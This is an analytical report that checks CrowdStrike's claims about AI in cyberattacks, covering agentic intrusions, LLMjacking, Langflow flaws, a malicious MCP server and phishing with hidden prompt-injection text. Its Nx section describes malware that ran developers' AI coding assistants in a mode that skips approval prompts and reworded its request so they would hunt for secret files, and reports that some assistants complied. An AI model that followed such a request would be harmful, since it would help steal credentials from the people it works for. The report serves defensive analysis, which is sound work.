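| Transcripts of the agent's work | What people asked for and what the agent did | What the attackers did elsewhere |

In August, Meyers told Cybersecurity Dive about the stylistic clues in the second row. They can support the claim that an attack was AI-assisted, but they don't show that an AI agent carried it out.

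Speed and adaptation together are more convincing evidence of an AI agent than either is separately. A person can adapt but can't keep up a command every three seconds, and most scripts are fast but follow a fixed plan. But a well-made script can choose between prepared branches, so an investigator would want to see a response that nobody is likely to have programmed in advance, such as a new program written to get around an unfamiliar error.

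Intrusions by AI agents also make CrowdStrike's statistics harder to interpret. In its February report, CrowdStrike calls interactive intrusions "human-driven", but an agent can use the same passwords and administration tools as a person, so its activity may look much the same in the telemetry. CrowdStrike doesn't explain in the report how it would classify intrusions by agents. If analysts count them as interactive, agents could account for part of any future rise in "human-driven" attacks.

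Transcripts can settle most of these questions, and investigators often get them because attackers are careless. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos security team also studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed, from machines running Claude Code and several competing tools. But such research misses attackers who protect their servers, and they may well be more skilled than the ones who get caught this way. The four groups in CrowdStrike's October report therefore aren't necessarily typical.

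Anthropic can see how people use Claude, so it doesn't depend on such mistakes. In September 2026 it reported disrupting several more operations, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). No provider can monitor attackers this way when they run an open model on a private server.

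Much of the detail comes from CrowdStrike alone. The VAULT PANDA and REVENANT SPIDER cases come from an executive's remarks at the company's own conference. For VAPOR PANDA, Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or a victim. But other organizations have also reported attacks by agents. Anthropic had its own logs, Palo Alto Networks investigated a different hacker, and the Dutch institute described a break-in on its own network. The existence of agentic intrusions is well supported, but figures such as the 1,100 commands and the 200 targets still come only from CrowdStrike.

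## The malicious prompts at more than 90 organizations

In the intrusions above, attackers ran their own AI agents. CrowdStrike's third headline claim, made in its press release, is that adversaries also exploited AI tools that victims had installed "at more than 90 organizations" by injecting malicious prompts.

The number comes from one paragraph about one campaign, on page 17 of the full report. In August 2025, an unidentified attacker uploaded tampered versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, the public registry where developers get JavaScript packages. The tampered code tried to get AI assistants on the developer's machine to help with a theft. CrowdStrike responded to "more than 90 customers whose systems were running" the code.

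The figure of more than 90 organizations counts customers who ran the attacker's code. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many of them had an AI assistant installed, how often an assistant followed the code's instructions, or whether any of these customers lost anything. Other security companies recovered much of the stolen data and found that the AI part of the attack failed more often than it worked.

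### How the attacker got into Nx

The Nx team's security advisory has a detailed timeline, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces. The main events, in US Eastern time, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| August 21 | The team adds a flawed automated check to its project on GitHub, and someone points out the flaw on X that evening |
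| August 22 | The team removes the check from the main copy of its code |
| August 24 | An attacker exploits the flaw through an outdated copy and steals the team's npm token |
| August 26, 6:32 pm | The attacker starts publishing tampered versions |
| 8:30 pm | A user raises the alarm on GitHub |
| 9:58 pm | A team member notices the warning |
| 10:44 pm | npm removes most of the tampered packages and blocks further publishing |
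| August 27, 6:20 am | npm removes two remaining packages |

The check was meant to ensure that the titles of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) followed the team's format. It pasted each title into a command, so any commands in the title would also run. The attacker used this to start a doctored version of the team's publishing job. That job had access to the npm token, a kind of password for releasing packages in the team's name, and sent it to the attacker.

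Nx was a good target because so many developers use it. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's postmortem, Strumpflohner gives about 6 million installs a week. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) give a lower figure, 4.6 million downloads, in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. At the lower rate, there would be about 110,000 downloads in four hours, though many of those were probably older, clean versions.

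Some victims ran the attacker's code just by opening the VS Code editor, because the Nx team's extension for it downloaded the newest version of Nx to check the version number.

Strumpflohner writes that the packages were active for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in an early analysis for the security company StepSecurity, gives a figure of just over five. According to the team's own timeline, the last two packages stayed up for almost twelve hours.

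### What the code stole without AI

The attacker's script ran automatically when npm installed the package. According to Deepwatch's *NX Breach*, it collected basic information about the machine, including GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords. These steps used ordinary code. The script then created a public repository on the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the data, lightly encoded, where anyone could download it.

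*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way. An unknown number of others ran the script without losing data, because it uploaded its results only if it could use GitHub's command-line program. Some of CrowdStrike's 90 customers may be among them.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked. GitHub took down the repositories quickly, but a stolen token keeps working until somebody cancels it. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after the takedown.

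The attackers had begun using them by August 28. They made victims' private repositories public, which exposed more passwords. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. A few days later, someone published more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organization.

At least one victim suffered much worse. MalwareTips' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access*, a forum post that quotes a Google report, describes an intruder who started with one developer's stolen GitHub token and used it to create an administrator role in the company's Amazon cloud account. The intruder then copied files and destroyed data in the live systems. The script could steal such a token without AI.

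### What the code asked the assistants to do

The script also looked for three AI assistants that developers run from the command line: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. These programs can read files and run commands, but normally ask the user before doing anything risky. If the script found one, it started the assistant in a mode that skips those questions and prompted it to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets.

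The assistant only had to write a list of file locations, and ordinary code uploaded the files. CrowdStrike's press release overstates the assistants' role when it says the prompts served "to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency". Only the first version of the prompt asked for cryptocurrency wallets, and later versions asked for configuration and other text files.

Google named the malware QuietVault. According to Google's description, as reported in Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*, it steals GitHub and npm tokens and uses AI tools to look for other potential secrets. Strumpflohner writes more cautiously that the script "attempted to use" the assistants.

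### How often the assistants complied

Wiz found at least one of the three assistants on roughly half of the victims' machines, and GitGuardian found one on 33%. The companies studied overlapping but different samples, which may explain the gap.

Many of the assistants present didn't work. Some Claude accounts had run out of credit, other assistants had login problems, and some copies of Claude couldn't enter the unrestricted mode until somebody approved it.

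Almost a quarter of the Claude runs that Wiz examined ended in a refusal. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because it is normally confined to its working folder. In many other cases, an assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz concluded that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz counted over 2,000 verified secrets in the leak, so less than 5% of them came from the AI search. With GitGuardian's lower count of about 1,100 working secrets, the share could be as high as 9%. Wiz had not seen any successful cryptocurrency theft.

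GitGuardian instead counted an attack as successful if the assistant wrote the list. This happened on 95 of the 366 systems where the script had targeted an assistant, or 26%. GitGuardian suggests that many of the other assistants refused, and some explicitly objected to what looked like credential theft. But refusals can't account for all of the other 74%, given Wiz's findings about broken setups and folder limits.

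For *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) separately ran the attacker's requests on a test machine. The results ranged from refusal to full compliance, and the same request could fail on one run and succeed on the next. The attacker rewrote the request at least three times in about two hours, and McCarty concluded that the attacker was testing it on victims in real time.

This inconsistency is a problem both for a thief, who gets one chance on each machine, and for anyone who relies on refusals as a defense. These rates are for the assistants of August 2025, and newer models may refuse more or less often.

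### What the 90 can and can't tell

The script sent a request only if it found an assistant, so the attacker injected no prompt at a customer with no assistant on the affected machines. The press release still counts that customer among the organizations where adversaries exploited AI tools.

If each of the 90 customers had one affected machine and resembled the victims that Wiz and GitGuardian studied, the script would have found an assistant at roughly 30 to 45 of them. In GitGuardian's data, an assistant produced the list on about 9% of all compromised systems, which would be about eight of the 90 customers.

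That number would be higher if some customers had many affected machines. If each machine has a 9% chance, a customer with ten of them has a 61% chance that at least one assistant complied. So the number of customers where an assistant helped the attacker could be anywhere from a handful to most of the 90, and CrowdStrike hasn't published the data needed to narrow that range.

The figure is also far too low to be a count of the attack's victims. About two-thirds of the 480 accounts whose private repositories became public, or roughly 320, belonged to organizations. Wiz notified more than 50 major organizations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected.

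Press coverage departed further from the figure's source. Dille (2026), in an article for MeriTalk, reported that adversaries "exploited more than 90 organizations" by manipulating AI tools with malicious prompts. This implies that the attackers used AI tools to get into each organization, but they got in through a tampered package. Dille had little reason to suspect this, because the press release mentions neither Nx nor npm. The release also refers to "adversaries" in the plural, which suggests a series of attacks.

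### Was it prompt injection?

CrowdStrike's AI chapter has one part on attackers who use AI and another on threats to AI systems. The Nx paragraph is in the first part and doesn't mention prompt injection. The chapter introduces that term three pages later, with the example of a phishing email that contained hidden instructions for an AI email filter. The press release instead puts the Nx case under the heading "AI Is the New Attack Surface" and describes it as "injecting malicious prompts".

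That is correct by a broad definition. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a blog post from two months earlier, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct type, an attacker submits adversarial prompts straight to an AI tool. In the indirect type, the attacker hides instructions in content the tool may read, such as a document or an email. The Nx script gave its request straight to the assistant, so it fits the direct type.

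The label is still misleading about where the weakness was. Indirect prompt injection works because a language model can treat text it is only supposed to process as instructions, so an outsider who can only send an email may gain some control over a program inside the company.

Something similar did happen earlier in the Nx attack, without AI. The automated check ran the title of a pull request as a command instead of treating it as text. The assistants, by contrast, received a direct request from a program running under the developer's account, just as they would from a script the developer had written, so only the content of the request could reveal that something was wrong.

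Blocking the package would have stopped the attack, but filtering emails and web pages for hidden instructions would not have. Tighter limits on the assistants would have stopped only the AI search, because the script already had the developer's access to the files and could have searched them itself.

Some versions of the request tried to make the search look legitimate. That is closer to what CrowdStrike calls a jailbreak, an attempt to override a model's restrictions. In a July 2026 post about combined techniques, CrowdStrike wrote that a simple "prompt injection" label isn't enough to understand an attack chain.

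McCarty more usefully describes this as an evolution of "living off the land", and Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* repeats the description. The phrase is the security industry's term for using trusted programs already on the victim's machine. Intruders have long done this with administration tools, and a developer's AI assistant is another program they can use.

### What the AI added

The attacker's first request mostly listed folders to search and file name patterns to look for. A programmer could write the same search in a few lines, and it would run the same way every time. In one of McCarty's tests, the assistant did little more than turn the request into an ordinary search command.

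That command failed on the test machine, a Mac, so the assistant rewrote it to work. A fixed script would have worked only if its author had anticipated the problem. Wiz counts this flexibility as an advantage of AI in malware, along with novelty that might get it past security software. An assistant could also, in principle, recognize a password file with an unusual name, although the small number of secrets it found suggests that this rarely happened. Wiz weighs these benefits against a loss of consistency, since each added condition is another way for the malware to fail.

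Using the victim's own assistant also has an advantage over FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG, which depended on access tokens for an outside service. The Nx attacker needed no account that an AI company could shut down, and the victims paid for the computing.

The AI search may have been harder to notice while it ran, because coding assistants normally read large numbers of files. But the package contained the request in plain English, and a scanner made by Gooding and colleagues' company, Socket, quickly flagged the tampered versions. A user reported the problem to the Nx team within two hours.

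### "Prompts are the New Malware"

In the press release, this slogan introduces the claim about the 90 organizations. CrowdStrike had already been using it to sell Falcon AIDR, which it launched on December 15, 2025, ten weeks before the report. The product monitors what people and programs send to AI systems and what comes back (CrowdStrike, 2025). SecurityBrief UK noted in its coverage that the company describes prompts as the new malware.

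The Nx attack is a poor example of the slogan because the attackers used conventional malware. The script would still have stolen the tokens and environment variables without the prompt, and the attackers could still have exposed the private repositories. They also needed the script to get the prompt to an assistant. ShaiHulud, which spread through npm the following month, also stole many kinds of credentials, and CrowdStrike describes no AI step in that attack.

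The slogan does describe a real change in what malicious code can look like. A sentence in plain English can now make a computer search for passwords, so software that inspects packages has to check their text as well as their code. Gooding and colleagues called the Nx attack one of the first supply chain attacks to abuse AI assistants in this way, and Kurmi called it the first documented case. Attackers' interest in these tools has grown since. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reported in September 2026 that Google linked the rapid adoption of AI coding tools to several large supply chain attacks.

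According to Strumpflohner, the Nx team replaced the npm token with a system that ties each release to its own build process, and a person must now approve every release with a second login factor. Outsiders' pull requests can no longer start automated jobs without approval. None of these fixes involved prompts. Strumpflohner also advises developers not to keep passwords and keys in plain text on their machines, which would have left the script and the assistants with less to find.

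## Other attacks on AI systems

In the Nx attack, a script misused AI assistants on developers' machines. CrowdStrike's February 2026 report describes several other attacks that involved companies' AI systems, most of them under the heading "Threats to AI systems". Besides a language model, an AI system includes the software that connects the model to other programs, the server that software runs on and the account that pays for the model. In most of these cases, the attackers targeted one of these other parts rather than the model.

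| Kind of attack | Example | What the attacker exploited | Did it target the model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | Langflow | A server that ran code from strangers | No, except for one ransomware program built to encrypt model files |
| Impostor | postmark-mcp | Trust in a tool that agents use | No |
| Manipulated input | Hidden text in a phishing email | A model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads | Yes |
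| Stolen access | LLMjacking | Somebody else's cloud account | No |

CrowdStrike itself writes that the threats AI brings into a business "are not fundamentally novel", though they give defenders more to protect.

### A flaw in Langflow

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents. It has a web address for checking code that users write themselves. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach that address could send it Python code without logging in, and the server would run it.

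MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the official record of the flaw, dates from April 7, 2025 and rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. On May 5, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. CISA set a deadline of May 26 to deal with it, according to GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws.

According to the official record, exploiting the flaw requires no account on the server and no action by any user. It is therefore odd that CrowdStrike writes that attackers "abused users' trust in AI development platforms" to exploit it.

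Attackers used the flaw as they would any other way into a server. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro described a campaign that used it to install Flodrix, malware that adds a computer to a remotely controlled network. CrowdStrike reports that other attackers stole credentials or deployed ransomware, and that operators of the Cerber ransomware distributed "hundreds of ransom notes". It doesn't give the number of victims, and because ransomware often leaves a note in every folder, the notes could have come from a few servers. CISA's entry gives some outside support for the ransomware claim. It lists ransomware use as "Unknown" in GCVE's copy from early February 2026, but as "Known" in the newer data from October.

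The Langflow flaw lets attackers run code on a server whether or not a model is attached. These servers are attractive targets because of the credentials people keep on them. In *JADEPUFFER*, a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) notes that they often hold keys for AI services and cloud accounts, and that people tend to set them up quickly without network controls. Clark describes an attacker, in Sysdig's judgment an AI agent, that got in through the same flaw and searched the server for keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. It then attacked a separate database server and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. The attacker never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying.

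The same attacker came closer to attacking a model in July 2026, after Sysdig published its report on the first attack. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the attacker returned to the Langflow server with ransomware aimed at about 180 file types, including the main formats for storing trained models and training data. Encrypting a model's file makes the model unusable but doesn't change how it behaves.

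It isn't clear that the program ever encrypted a real organization's model. The attacker's first attempt to download it onto the Langflow server failed, and Sysdig's researchers got their copy from the attacker's own server. The Langflow server may also have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text "planted" for the attacker to read and a "jail" that held the attacker's files.

Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's custom model costs $75,000 to $500,000. A company with a recent backup of the model's files would lose only the work done since then, as Clark acknowledges after calling a trained model the one thing an organization can't simply restore.

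Updating to version 1.3.0 closed this hole but not the ones researchers found later. By late August 2026, CISA's list included six Langflow flaws (CrowdSec, *CVE-2026-33497*, 2026). *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through another flaw that lets outsiders run code without logging in. In November, Langflow 1.13.0 fixed two more critical flaws (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*, 2026).

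### The false Postmark server

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. An MCP server is a program that connects an AI agent to an outside service. In 2025, someone unaffiliated with Postmark published an MCP server for it on npm under the name postmark-mcp. The impostor could use that name because Postmark hadn't yet put its own MCP server on npm.

The package's first fifteen versions worked as advertised. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the change, version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address outside the victim's company. Anyone who checked the package when they installed it but not when they updated it would have missed the change.

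An agent has to rely on its connections because it can't inspect their code. If an employee asks an agent to email an invoice, the agent passes the recipient and the text to the MCP server, which sends the message through the company's Postmark account and reports success. Because postmark-mcp added the extra recipient after the model had made its request, even a very cautious model had no reason to refuse. In the Nx attack, by contrast, the assistants received a suspicious request, and some refused it.

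An ordinary program using the package would have leaked the same emails, but an agent may use a tool hundreds of times with nobody watching. Koi also points out that developers often install MCP servers without their company's security team knowing.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which it took to mean 300 organizations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that would be 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The estimate could be too high because it treats every download as a separate organization, although one company can download a package many times and automated scanners download packages too. It could also be too low because it includes only one week of downloads. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but that didn't remove it from machines where it was already installed.

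North Korean groups have since used AI development software to reach programmers. According to CrowdStrike, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA shared legitimate-looking software projects with people at cryptocurrency companies in January and February 2026. When a developer opened one in a particular AI-centered code editor, the editor automatically ran hidden commands. The commands ran through the editor's terminal or task-running feature, not through a model, although CrowdStrike presents this as an AI supply chain attack.

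STARDUST CHOLLIMA inserted a malicious npm package into 131 Mastra packages, according to CrowdStrike's August press release. The release also calls these "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks", but that must be a mistake, because Mastra is a single framework for building agents.

### Hidden text in a phishing email

The phishing email that CrowdStrike describes is a case of indirect prompt injection. Attackers added text that a human reader wouldn't see, to confuse a model that screened incoming mail and make the email more likely to reach its target.

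This is the only case in the February report's section on threats to AI that involves an attempt to change what the model does. It is also the least detailed. CrowdStrike calls it "one reported case" without saying who reported it, what mail filter the attackers faced or whether the email got through. The company adds that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

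Hidden text that usually fails to fool a filter can still help an attacker who sends a lot of email. If it got 2% of 50,000 phishing emails past a filter that would otherwise have stopped them all, 1,000 would arrive. But ordinary software can look for hidden text, so adding it may also make an email easier to catch. One case with an unknown outcome isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

### Stolen access to models

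In November 2025, attackers compromised 690 npm packages to spread a new version of ShaiHulud, malware that steals credentials and copies itself. CrowdStrike ran an experiment with publicly exposed credentials to see how thieves use the ones such malware collects. One thief looked up what the account could do, then tried to call a Claude 3 model in seven of the cloud provider's regions. Cloud companies often set access and usage limits separately for each region, so the thief was probably looking for one where the model was available.

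CrowdStrike reports a single instance and doesn't say how many people tried the credentials. The case shows that at least one thief looked for AI models, but not how often this happens. The report includes the test in its section on attackers' use of AI, which fits because the thief wanted to use a model, not harm it.

Using stolen credentials to run AI models on someone else's cloud account is called LLMjacking. CrowdStrike's August report describes a case from May 2026, in which the attacker had a long-term access key to a company's cloud account:

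1. The attacker identified the account and tested its permissions with trial commands that don't change anything.
2. An attempt to call a model failed, partly because nobody had filled in the cloud provider's form about the intended use.
3. The attacker created a temporary login with administrator rights and named it to look like an ordinary session.
4. The attacker submitted the missing form, probably through the provider's website.
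5. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, before the provider's rate limit cut the flow to a trickle.

That is about 1,700 requests a second. CrowdStrike thinks most of them came from the attacker's customers, because the requests varied in length, went to many models and produced a wide range of error messages. The attacker also sent tiny messages to one large model, apparently to check that the service was still up. So the attacker was probably running a business that resold access to AI models and left the account's owner with the bill.

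CrowdStrike doesn't say how large the bill was, and some of the requests it counted failed. If all 200,000 requests had succeeded at an average of one cent each, the two minutes would have cost $2,000, and an hour at that rate would have cost $60,000. THE Journal points out that the owner can also run out of quota and have its own services disrupted, even if the thief takes no data.

The models worked normally and answered the attacker as they would have answered a paying customer. The weak point was the access key. The provider's form might have kept out a stranger, but the attacker got past it by filling it in.

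### Malware advertised as AI

CrowdStrike's two pages on threats to AI systems also cover malware disguised as AI products, although the company notes that this doesn't target AI directly. Criminals presented BRASH SPIDER's Doshell Stealer and COOKIE SPIDER's SHAMOS as language models, including DeepSeek, or as promotional material for fictitious AI projects.

In one SHAMOS campaign, advertisements used shared ChatGPT links to trick people who were searching for Mac help into running malicious commands. ChatGPT users can publish their conversations as web pages, which look trustworthy because they have genuine ChatGPT addresses.

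The victims in these cases were ordinary computer users, who didn't need to own an AI system. Criminals have long disguised malware as whatever people want to download, so these cases don't belong in a count of attacks on AI.

### What the 16% is a share of

In its August report, CrowdStrike says "AI Model Access" made up 16% of the MITRE ATLAS techniques it observed from July 2025 to June 2026. ATLAS is MITRE's public catalog of attack methods that involve AI. Like MITRE's more general ATT&CK catalog, it sorts techniques by the attacker's aim, such as getting into a system or collecting data. AI Model Access is one of those aims and covers ways of getting some level of access to a model.

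The 16% is AI Model Access's share of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike recorded, not its share of all attacks. For example, if analysts studied 1,000 intrusions and recorded 50 uses of ATLAS techniques, eight of them AI Model Access, the share would be 16%, even though at most 0.8% of the intrusions involved access to a model. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the real totals or say whether it counted each technique once or every time it appeared.

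The ATLAS figures also mix attacks on AI with attackers' own use of it. CrowdStrike says its mapping covers "both AI-enabled and AI-targeted operations", and it defines AI Model Access without specifying whose model the attacker reaches. Malware that sends requests to a public model, as FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG did, could fall into the same category as a break-in at a company's AI service.

Neither of CrowdStrike's two examples shows anyone getting into a model. In the first, attackers tried to plant a malicious MCP server setting on one of CrowdStrike's decoy servers to steal configuration data, which could include a key to a model. In the second, an attacker exploited AI-related software at a customer to install a cryptocurrency miner, which used the server's processors and didn't need a model.

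News coverage left out most of these limits. SiliconANGLE introduced the figure by saying that AI infrastructure "is now being probed directly", and THE Journal used it to illustrate how attackers get in through AI-related infrastructure. Some of the 16% presumably consists of such attacks, but the report doesn't say how much.

A further 8% of the ATLAS techniques fall under "Impact", which covers sabotage and disruption. The most common was Cost Harvesting, which CrowdStrike defines as running up a victim's AI costs to cause financial harm. The company discusses LLMjacking under this heading, but it fits poorly because someone who resells stolen access wants it to last, and a huge bill is likely to get the account shut down.

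### Counts from outside CrowdStrike

Other organizations have published few 2026 figures on how often attackers target AI systems, and the most specific ones cover only Langflow. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, runs decoy servers that record attempted attacks. According to GCVE, these servers received nine connections aimed at CVE-2025-3248, a Langflow flaw, on October 28, 2026, and the 90-day average was ten. Attackers were therefore still trying to exploit the flaw a year and a half after its publication, though these decoys recorded few attempts.

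Between August 19 and 31, the security company CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 internet addresses to exploit a different Langflow flaw. The flaw lets an outsider read files on the server, including the secret key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. CrowdSec classed the activity as "Limited Exploitation".

Neither count measures how many servers the attackers got into, because one attacker can use many addresses and a request to an already updated server does nothing. The counts also can't be compared with each other, because they come from different networks and concern different flaws. Estimating the risk to a company that runs Langflow would also require knowing how many vulnerable servers were online at the time.

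## What other organizations' incident data show

Other security companies also investigate break-ins and see what happened to the victims, but they rarely see what the attackers typed into a chatbot. AI companies, which look for criminals among their own users, can read those conversations but often can't tell whether a break-in followed.

Mandiant reports on its own investigations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and others. According to the blog post *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), the dataset holds more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in 145 countries. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers major incidents that the company's response team handled.

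Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes accounts the company had banned. Google Threat Intelligence Group updates its tracker of attackers' AI use every few months.

| Company | Sample | Period | Unit counted | Headline number on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Telemetry from its customers | 2025 against 2024 | Attacks by groups known to use AI | Up 89% |
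| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of investigations | 2025 | Intrusions | None |
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | Breaches | None for breaches |
| Palo Alto Networks | Over 750 major incidents | 2025 | Incidents | None |
| Anthropic | 832 banned accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts | 67% used Claude to develop malware |
| Google | Gemini misuse, Mandiant's cases and other research | Several updates a year | Individual cases | None |

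### How one break-in would appear in each dataset

Suppose a ransomware gang gets into a company through an unpatched VPN appliance, then asks Gemini for a script that steals passwords from the backup server. If CrowdStrike detects the break-in and lists the gang as an AI user, it probably includes the break-in in the attack count used to calculate the 89% rise, whether or not it knows about the script. If the victim hires Mandiant, Mandiant records an intrusion that began with an exploit. Verizon records a breach if the gang reached confidential data and one of Verizon's contributors shares the case with it.

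Google may see the request to Gemini without knowing whose backup server it concerns. Anthropic sees nothing, because the gang didn't use Claude.

All of these records would be accurate, but only Google's would be sure to contain direct evidence of AI use. Much of the apparent disagreement between the reports comes from such differences in what they record.

### What investigators say about AI

The full *M-Trends* report has more than 80 pages, one of which covers AI. Kutscher writes that attackers adopted AI tools in 2025 "to achieve productivity gains", particularly in scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The page doesn't give the number or share of investigations in which Mandiant found AI use.

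Its one example of attackers using AI inside a victim's systems is QuietVault, the malware from the Nx attack. CrowdStrike's claim about more than 90 organizations comes from the same attack, so the two reports describe the same event.

Mandiant's judgment that breaches in 2025 weren't "the direct result of AI" uses a much stricter test than CrowdStrike's count of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. A gang that breaks in through an old flaw and later runs a script written by a chatbot has used AI, but it got in because of the flaw. The two findings can both be right, because CrowdStrike can count that intrusion toward the 89% while Mandiant attributes it to poor maintenance.

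Verizon's report similarly describes AI's main impact as "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). It adds that this assessment might already be obsolete because AI is advancing so quickly. Its data end in October 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that raised widespread concern about hacking.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), is less restrained than the report and describes AI as "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". CrowdStrike's press release is also less restrained than its report.

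Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) goes further than Mandiant and calls AI a "force multiplier". As support, it cites a fourfold increase in how quickly the fastest attackers stole data. But like CrowdStrike's breakout time, that figure measures speed, not AI use. The uses of AI it lists are also familiar. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), attackers automated reconnaissance, phishing, scripting and extortion.

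The company also found that most breaches still succeed because of preventable gaps in visibility and security controls. The three investigators agree on this, and CrowdStrike's case reports are consistent with it.

### How attackers got in

Mandiant could identify the first way in for only some of its investigations. Among those, the shares were:

| Way in | Share in 2025 | Share in 2024, where given |
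|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | |
| Voice phishing | 11% | |
| Access that another group had already gained | 10% | 8% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Compromised or malicious websites and ads | 8% | |
| Email phishing | 6% | 14% |
| Insiders | 6% | 5% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | |
| Other | 13% | |

Verizon's figure for exploits, 31% of breaches, is almost the same as Mandiant's. Exploits have topped Mandiant's list for six years, but this is the first edition of Verizon's report in 19 years in which they overtook stolen credentials.

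Palo Alto Networks appears to disagree with both. It classes 65% of initial access as identity-based and says identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. Mandiant's shares for voice phishing, email phishing and stolen credentials add up to 26%. Everything on Mandiant's list except exploits comes to 68%, so Palo Alto Networks would have to count nearly all of that as identity-based to reach 65%. Either its definition of identity is very broad or its clients suffer different attacks from Mandiant's.

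The 90% figure is easier to reconcile, because one intrusion can begin with an exploit and also involve an identity weakness. An intruder who enters through a software flaw may still need somebody's password to reach the next machine. The decline in stolen credentials as a way in also doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's figure of 82% malware-free detections, because that figure includes later steps of an intrusion.

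None of these shares measures AI use. An attacker can write an exploit or a phishing email with a model or without one.

Verizon's press release says that 31% of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world", a phrase that makes the figure easy to misread. *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (ThaiCERT, 2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, presented the 31% as the share of breaches that involved AI-assisted attacks. The figure includes every breach that began with an exploit, so the share that began with an AI-assisted exploit could be far smaller.

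Verizon's website misstates another number from the report. The report found that a typical attacker sought AI help with 15 different techniques, but the page advertising it shows "15%" above the words "different attack techniques are now being bolstered by generative AI". The percent sign is presumably a mistake, but even without it, the page would present a typical attacker's figure as the total for all attackers.

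### The 832 banned Claude accounts

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. This produced 13,873 observations. The most informative result is how the uses were distributed:

| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
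| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or evading security tools | 55% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

So most of them wanted help with preparation, and few used Claude for lateral movement. This fits CrowdStrike's case reports, where AI mostly wrote scripts, translated text and created identities. It also fits Google's finding that attackers most often use models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

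Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts that had enough detail to match against the catalog, so they aren't a random sample, even of the accounts Anthropic banned. This selection probably favors people who used Claude heavily. They also treat each account as one actor, although a person can open several accounts and a group can share one.

Verizon's analysis of AI use is based on the same company's data. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the analysis covered 793 Claude users from March 2025 to February 2026. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that some sought help with 40 or 50 techniques, but that uncommon techniques made up less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions.

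What attackers ask AI for can differ widely from what gets them into a network. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining access, according to theCUBE Research's *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* (2026). In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing accounted for 6% of the known ways in, less than half its share the year before. Perhaps most of the AI-written emails failed, or attackers never sent some of the ones they requested. The categories may also differ, since Mandiant counts phone calls separately.

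### More dangerous users, or better detection?

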